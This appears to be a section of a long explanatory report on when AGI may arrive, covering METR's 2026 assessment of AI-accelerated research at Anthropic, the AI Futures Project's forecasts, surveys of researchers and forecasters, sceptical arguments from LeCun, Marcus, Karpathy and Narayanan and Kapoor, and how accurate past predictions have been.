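The 1.04 is the lowest estimate from a METR study of developers' speed, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR (2026) considers its result too low, because developers held back tasks they would have hated to do without AI. The 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Both numbers describe the present, but the choice between them moves the date by two and a half years. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The uplift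 method thus replaces a guess about an unfamiliar future AI with a question about how much AI speeds up today's engineers, which better studies could settle.

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group raised this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

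The group ran two other versions of its model, one using time horizons and the other using the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three versions gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admitted that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

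Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, allowed more for error. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80% because the model might be wrong in ways nobody had thought of.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure how far AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely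 use the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR concluded that growth had become about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

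METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

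The published graph can also be read in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. A jump from introducing a larger class of model would bring the forecast date closer only once, while faster growth would keep bringing it closer.

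Anthropic had played down the acceleration in August. Its public risk report said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

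Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. To meet it, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. The company cited its expectations of future models, so the statement adds little to METR's measurement of the past.

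### How much faster the researchers work

Cotra argues that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Models improve through better software and more computing power. If software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power matter equally, doubling research output without extra computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is a tenfold speedup, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

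In the August calculation, an uplift of 10 would leave only about five months until the Automated Coder. Research labour isn't the same as coding, but the comparison shows how extreme Cotra's number is. That number would be much lower if the true acceleration were 1.4.

Other evidence supports a smaller but still large effect. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) infers, using standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. The inference fails if the new code is wordier or worse than the old, and others at METR disagree.

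A randomised experiment avoids both problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be greater. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

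Research also requires skill in choosing experiments, which AI researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

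METR's November update had a less favourable result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The two results are compatible if AI is good at choosing steps towards a given goal but poor at deciding which goals are worth having. At the online shop, deciding which goals are worth having is closer to the product manager's job than the developer's.

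### The forecasts through 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In spring they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, after adopting METR's new set of tasks, on which horizons grew faster, and seeing the results of newer models. In August they moved the dates only slightly earlier.

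Forecasts changed much more after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now consider it likely that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which they describe as able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

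They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July to December 2027 |
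| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures with METR's speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the simulated futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May. The methods are far from independent, because most use data from the same company over the same year, and two rely on self-reports from its staff.

The group took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about that). Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. When an event that improbable seems to have happened, either the model or the measurement is badly wrong. The group mostly blamed its model, but couldn't establish which part of it had failed.

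The measurement itself is open to some doubt. If the true acceleration were 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, AI's share would be about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so 1.3 would hardly have surprised him. Much of the November revision therefore depends on whether Anthropic's own scale or the wider comparison is the better measure.

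All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although the forecasters call for a pause. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50% on that assumption, but there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance falls to 35%.

### Where the trends could mislead

Benchmark tasks are tidier than jobs, so benchmarks may greatly overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index met Epoch AI's standard for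 employees on tasks taken from its own work.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they trail the benchmarks by a year and a half. That lag would rule out most of the 2027 dates but make little difference to a ten-year forecast. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict, which is more damaging to these forecasts. If it doubled only once a year, those five doublings would take until late 2031, and a working year would be even further off. Four months is a short period for estimating a rate, so the next year of company data should be more informative than another benchmark record.

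People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and because respondents are known to estimate such effects poorly. The AI Futures Project replies that a constant exaggeration would not change the growth rate. That is true if staff always overstate the part of uplift above 1 by the same factor. If they overstated it threefold, the April uplift was really 2, and correcting it delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by eight months. But the exaggeration may have grown as the tools improved. If true uplift rose from 1.25 to 2 while reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, the raw doubling time was three and a half months instead of two.

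Exponential trends also end when something they depend on runs short. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A company that uses 2% of its computing power for this can increase that amount 25-fold just by raising the share to 50%, but it then has little room left to grow this way. The essay expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's 3.6-month doubling time does not show a slowdown yet.

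Training data could run short as well. The August model was built on the assumption that data would improve in step with algorithms, and Lifland thought modelling data separately would probably make the forecast dates a little later. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

Funding sets a firmer limit on these trends. If Anthropic's annual revenue grew tenfold a year for two more years, it would rise from $65 billion in August 2026 to $6.5 trillion, about a fifth of the American economy. Growth has to slow before then unless AI transforms the economy first, and the AI Futures Project already assumes five- to sevenfold growth. Companies pay for much of their computing power with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue to grow, so slower revenue growth would eventually mean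 fewer chips and slower progress. This would come too late to affect a forecast for 2027 much, but it matters more for the early 2030s. If AI hasn't automated its own research by the time spending levels off, the remaining doublings could take much longer than the earlier ones.

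## The case for later dates

Most of the forecasts so far put AGI a few years away. But the largest groups of experts surveyed gave dates around the middle of the century, and several well-known researchers have specific reasons to think today's systems will fall short. The results of 2026, especially in mathematics, tested some of those reasons harder than expected.

### What AI researchers expected

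In October 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited took part, which is usual for a survey this large, and most groups responded at similar rates.

The answers on HLMI came from 1,714 people, and those on full automation of labor came from 774. Each respondent gave three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, it gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

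A straight line between the two HLMI dates gives about a 30% chance of HLMI by the end of 2036, and the corresponding figure for full automation is just under 10%. Both milestones are much harder to reach than AGI as defined here, because they include surgery, driving and house wiring and require machines to beat people at everything. Nobody asked the researchers for a date for most cognitive work, but it would presumably have been earlier.

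The AI researchers surveyed also named occupations they thought would be among the last to be automated. When Grace and colleagues grouped the answers into job families, "Computer and Mathematical" was the most common, with 91 answers, and management came fourth, with 49. The researchers therefore named work like their own most often, which is the opposite of what company leaders say about software. The researchers may know best how hard that work is, but people also tend to see the difficulties of their own job more clearly than those of other people's jobs.

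### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Yet the median for full automation of labor has been more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI in all three surveys the group has run, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they list some possible causes:

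- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last.
- Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
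- Some may have answered when firms would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The first cause can't explain much on its own, because the researchers would have had to consider a collapse of science very likely for it to add 69 years. The second seems more promising. Someone asked about "every task" can imagine a very clever machine and estimate when it will arrive, whereas someone who has just named the occupation they think is hardest to automate will estimate a date for that occupation. On this reading, the later answer is the more careful one, but it is about the last job to be automated, which is of little interest to a junior developer.

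Even the form of the answer made a large difference. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, which implied 34 years. The same survey could therefore have reported 2040 or 2057, a gap of 17 years, which is slightly more than the ten to fifteen years Sarma and colleagues estimate for such effects.

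Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning the answers into a single date also requires judgement, both in fitting the curves and in averaging them. If half of a group is certain of 2035 and the other half is certain of 2100, the average probability jumps to 50% in 2035 and stays there for 65 years. One person changing sides can then move the median by decades, and neither date describes the group as a whole.

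The real curve for full automation is nearly as flat. It climbs 40 percentage points in 79 years, or about half a point a year, so if everyone became ten points more confident, the median would move about twenty years earlier. This may be why the median fell from 2164 to 2116 in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period in which ChatGPT came out. The HLMI median fell thirteen years over the same period, after moving only one year in the previous six. The exact year 2116 means very little, but the figure does show that many researchers doubted full automation would come within their lifetimes.

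The 2023 answers are also old. A similar survey from December 2024 covered over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. A more recent survey shows how worried researchers have become, but not when they expect AGI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked a differently worded question, about 35% preferred slower progress.

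### Forecasters and expert panels in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts regular questions to AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026 that asked about AGI. It required a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

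1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The first condition is much stricter than requiring a system to match people at most cognitive work. A system that surpassed nearly all developers but only the average diplomat would fail it. The second is less strict than HLMI, because a firm has no financial reason to replace an employee with a machine that costs five times as much.

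The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but these dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered 80% likely. On that condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, so their overall chance by 2039 is about 20%, and their chance by the end of 2036 must be lower. By the same arithmetic, they reach an even chance only in the late 2050s. Multiplying one median by another is rough, but the adjustment is too large to ignore. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, and that agreement could come some time after the system itself.

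Yet the same experts expect AI to have enormous effects well before 2050. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% chance that it would be greater. So someone can accept LEAP's date for AGI and still expect office work to be very different by 2040.

LEAP's short-term forecasts of AI progress on METR's tasks were already too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the forecasting round closed. If that horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's headline figure does, it will reach eight hours in five months. An expert who saw this should probably move their AGI date closer, but by less than four years, because they could have underestimated progress on the benchmark and still correctly judged how far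 the benchmark is from a job.

Metaculus forecasters are much more bullish. Its main AGI question has attracted about 1,800 of them, and it requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person using text, images and sound
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions
- score at least 75% on every subject of a broad academic exam and 90% on average
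- solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt

In April 2026 Metaculus listed August 2032 as the community's estimate. *AGI Timelines* (2026), a newsletter and a weaker source, gives the February estimate as 2031. The model car may well be the last item on the test that AI manages, and no item resembles running a project for six months. This fits 80,000 Hours' complaint that the test is both too strict and too lax.

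| Forecast | When people answered | Median | Rough chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | October 2023 | 2116 | Just under 10% |
| LEAP experts, AGI | April to May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Under 20% |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | October 2023 | 2047 | About 30% |
| Metaculus, AGI | By April 2026 | August 2032 | Over 50% |

None of these people had seen the autumn's mathematical results or METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The LEAP panel is the best evidence for later dates because its answers are recent and its definition covers only non-physical work. Even so, "under 20%" is far from zero, and anyone planning a forty-year career would want to take it seriously.

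### LeCun and the need for a different architecture

Yann LeCun argues that language models are the wrong kind of machine for reaching AGI because they learn mainly from text, which leaves out most of what people know about how the world behaves. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large model is trained on, yet the child understands objects and causes in a way the model does not. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system with a "world model", which would learn, largely from video, to predict the consequences of actions in abstract terms. The system would plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

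He has also offered a mathematical argument against models that write one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then:

P = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in ten thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time. At 100,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer falls to about one in 22,000. If models worked this way, they would almost never complete a long piece of reasoning correctly.

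The results of 2026 are strong evidence against this second argument. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where one serious error can invalidate a proof. The argument wrongly assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Models now reread their work, find steps that fail and try others, so an early mistake need not make the final answer wrong. The results also make it hard to maintain that language models only recombine known solutions, since nobody had solved these problems before.

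Success in mathematics doesn't refute LeCun's argument about the physical world, because mathematics requires no knowledge of how a cup falls or a child moves. His argument matters a great deal for HLMI, which includes surgery and wiring, but much less for a product manager, who works mostly with text, numbers and conversations. A defender of LeCun could say that judging how customers will react to a delayed redesign also takes a world model, one of people, and mathematical proofs can't show whether that is true.

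Even if his argument were entirely right, AGI could still arrive by 2036. In 2024 he said that getting the kind of system he proposes to work would take years, perhaps a decade. If the present approach fails and his succeeds on that schedule, the first of the four predictions could come true.

### Marcus and the problem of reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to those they trained on and fail unpredictably on others. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* predicted that making networks bigger would not fix this and recommended combining them with systems that follow explicit rules. The unpredictability is the main problem for an employer. A firm can avoid giving spreadsheets to an assistant who is always bad at them, but it has to constantly check the work of one who is usually excellent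 and occasionally invents a figure.

Marcus has underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that came a year later, and that Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

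But success in mathematics doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a computer or a mathematician can discard the failed attempts. A model that finds a correct proof in 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. If a program can recognise the correct proof, the failed attempts waste only computing time. The online shop can't retry the decision to postpone its redesign 500 times and keep the best outcome. Marcus could even count the success in mathematics as support for his view, since a network paired with a proof checker is the sort of hybrid he has recommended.

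In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on tasks closer to office work. They derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and had experienced workers evaluate AI's answers, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

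The broad, steady improvement weakens any claim that whole areas of text work are out of reach, which seems to favor early dates. But the remaining failures are serious, because they fall short of even "minimally sufficient quality", a standard few managers would accept from a senior employee. Errors also accumulate when tasks depend on one another. If each task succeeds 97% of the time, ten in a row all succeed 74% of the time, and at 88% only 28% of the time.

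The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly when AI would do this work dependably. Over those fifteen months, the success rate rose from 60% to 70%, which raised the odds of success from 1.5 to about 2.3. At that pace, the odds double about every two years, and AI would reach 99% on these tasks around 2036. This is probably the best quantitative argument for later dates, because it concerns ordinary work and relies on the judgement of people who do it.

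METR's measurements lead to a very different answer. The hypothetical agent from the account of time horizons has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a 99% horizon of five minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to eight hours would take 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months each, provided that success keeps falling off with task length in the same way. So the date by which AI becomes reliable depends mainly on whether its performance on office tasks improves as it has on METR's software tasks or as it did on the tasks Mertens and colleagues studied. Their measurements stop before the fast progress of 2026, and repeating them with current models would be more useful to employers than further AI proofs of theorems.

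### Karpathy and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI for Tesla's driver-assistance software, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. He expected useful agents to take the whole decade to develop. He said they could not yet operate a computer well, handle enough kinds of input besides text, or learn continuously. A new colleague who is told once that the finance team closes its books on the 25th will remember it, but a model starts every session as it left training, so someone has to supply the information again.

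He also warned, from his experience with self-driving cars, that demonstrations are misleading. He described a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and getting to 99.9% takes as much again. If each of those two steps took three years, a product that worked 90% of the time in 2026 would reach 99.9% in 2032.

His forecast of a decade from October 2025 falls within the claim's ten years, though it is often quoted as sceptical. Parts of it soon became outdated. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write most of it. His complaint about how well agents use computers is also weaker now that GPT-6 Astra works across browsers and desktop programs.

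The mathematical results provide little evidence about continuous learning, because everything a model needs to attack an open problem is in the problem statement and the published literature. A proof is just as good if the model forgets it the next day. But much of an experienced employee's value comes from what they have learned about one company, such as which client always changes its mind, why the checkout code has an odd exception, and whose approval matters.

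Agents can work around this by keeping notes and reading them before each task. Notes work well for facts that somebody thought to write down, but less well for skill, just as a diary of violin lessons can't replace practice. It is still unclear how far better notes and longer memories can substitute for real learning. This probably matters more to middle managers than to developers, because a developer can recover a good deal by reading the code, while most of what a manager knows about a team isn't written down.

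### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations restructure around them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption can't go faster than people can establish that a system is safe, and a better model doesn't shorten a clinical trial by much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

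One argument for later dates is compatible with AGI arriving early. Its proponents doubt that AGI will be a turning point at all, because a firm that gains access to a more capable system still has the same contracts, regulations and habits the next day. Of the arguments for later dates, this is the hardest to refute by releasing a better model.

The evidence on adoption in 2026 is mixed. People have bought AI faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. AI also assisted in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, against a forecast of 4%. But about 94% of tasks were still done without it, three years after ChatGPT appeared, and neither GDP nor employment had changed much by October 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict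 this, since buying a subscription belongs to their third stage and reorganising a department to the fourth.

Their opponents reply that the comparison with older technologies no longer applies once AI can do a whole job. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors. An AI that works like a remote employee could log in to the existing systems, read the handbook and start work. It could also do much of the reorganising itself, which would remove some of the delay. But someone would still have to decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, and firms also have economic reasons to keep people after a machine can do the work.

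The mathematical proofs barely weaken this argument, because publishing a theorem requires nobody's permission, while a bank that wants to dismiss its project managers has to satisfy regulators, customers and its own directors. The effect on the ten-year claim depends on how long this delays replacement. The invented forecaster at the start gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If firms then need five years to replace their staff, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2031, and the same forecaster gives that a 35% chance.

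## How accurate predictions of AGI dates have been

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that had passed by 2020 was wrong. But AI has often reached narrower abilities, such as winning a medal in a mathematics contest, years earlier than forecast.

### The first dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". They still couldn't in 1985. His milestone is close to HLMI, except that he didn't require the machines to be cheaper than people.

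In a 1970 Life magazine article about the robot Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, so by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the quotation is weak evidence of what Minsky believed and even weaker evidence of what his colleagues believed.

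A poll from about two years later suggests that most researchers were more cautious. According to Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), the AI researcher Donald Michie reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, though the poll is less well known than Simon's and Minsky's predictions.

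### Ninety-five collected predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year. For a range he used the midpoint, so "2030 to 2040" would become 2035. If a forecaster gave a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI, he used that year. If someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used their date unchanged. He counted a group of experts as one prediction, using the median member's date, so Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists seems to have had the same weight as one person's prediction.

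The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or so, but about a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the research sound important, but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a joke that researchers always predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions they could check, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

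The study is best known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. That finding came from a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the database recorded how each person had reached their date, not whether they were an expert. One possible entry, "expert authority", covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala apparently took it to mean that the person was an expert. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues still quoted the original finding in 2026.

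Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but they suggest that people working directly on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

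### Surveys that can be scored

AGI forecasts are hard to score, but Grace's team also asked researchers about specific tasks. In its 2016 survey, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 of them, including folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 by February 2023. The researchers had expected about nine, which he worked out by adding up their probabilities. (Someone who gives each of ten tasks a 30% chance expects three of them to happen.)

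He also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, or 0.19 in another version of the article. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have made their score worse, so they had judged the overall pace well.

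The researchers were less good at judging which tasks would come first. A forecaster who knew only that AI would manage 10 of the 32 tasks could have given each one a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. This comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down. He found that AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Their mistakes therefore made office work look safer from automation than it was. For example, they expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

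When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the predictions were much less accurate. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the 2016 group had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. The 2022 group was too late on all nine of the tasks that AI had achieved by the time he checked. Some of these had happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and completed five more tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

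Alexander's explanation is that researchers partly answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year is. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and repeating the same wait, which would have moved it six years. A researcher who answered "six years" in both surveys about something that happened in 2022 would have been right in the first survey and six years too late in the second. Some of the 2016 survey's success may therefore have been luck.

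The answers changed surprisingly little after ChatGPT's release. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for the same 32 tasks had moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them had moved later. The researchers surveyed thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. It took less than three years. In September 2026, as Scientific American reported, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours.

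### Experienced forecasters were more surprised

AI researchers aren't trained in forecasting, so people with a good forecasting record might do better. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of these were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

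| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four events had been independent, the superforecasters would have put the chance of all four happening at about one in 32,000, and the experts at about one in 500. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so this was closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier forecast that also underestimated progress, predicting that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, when the actual score was 50.3%.

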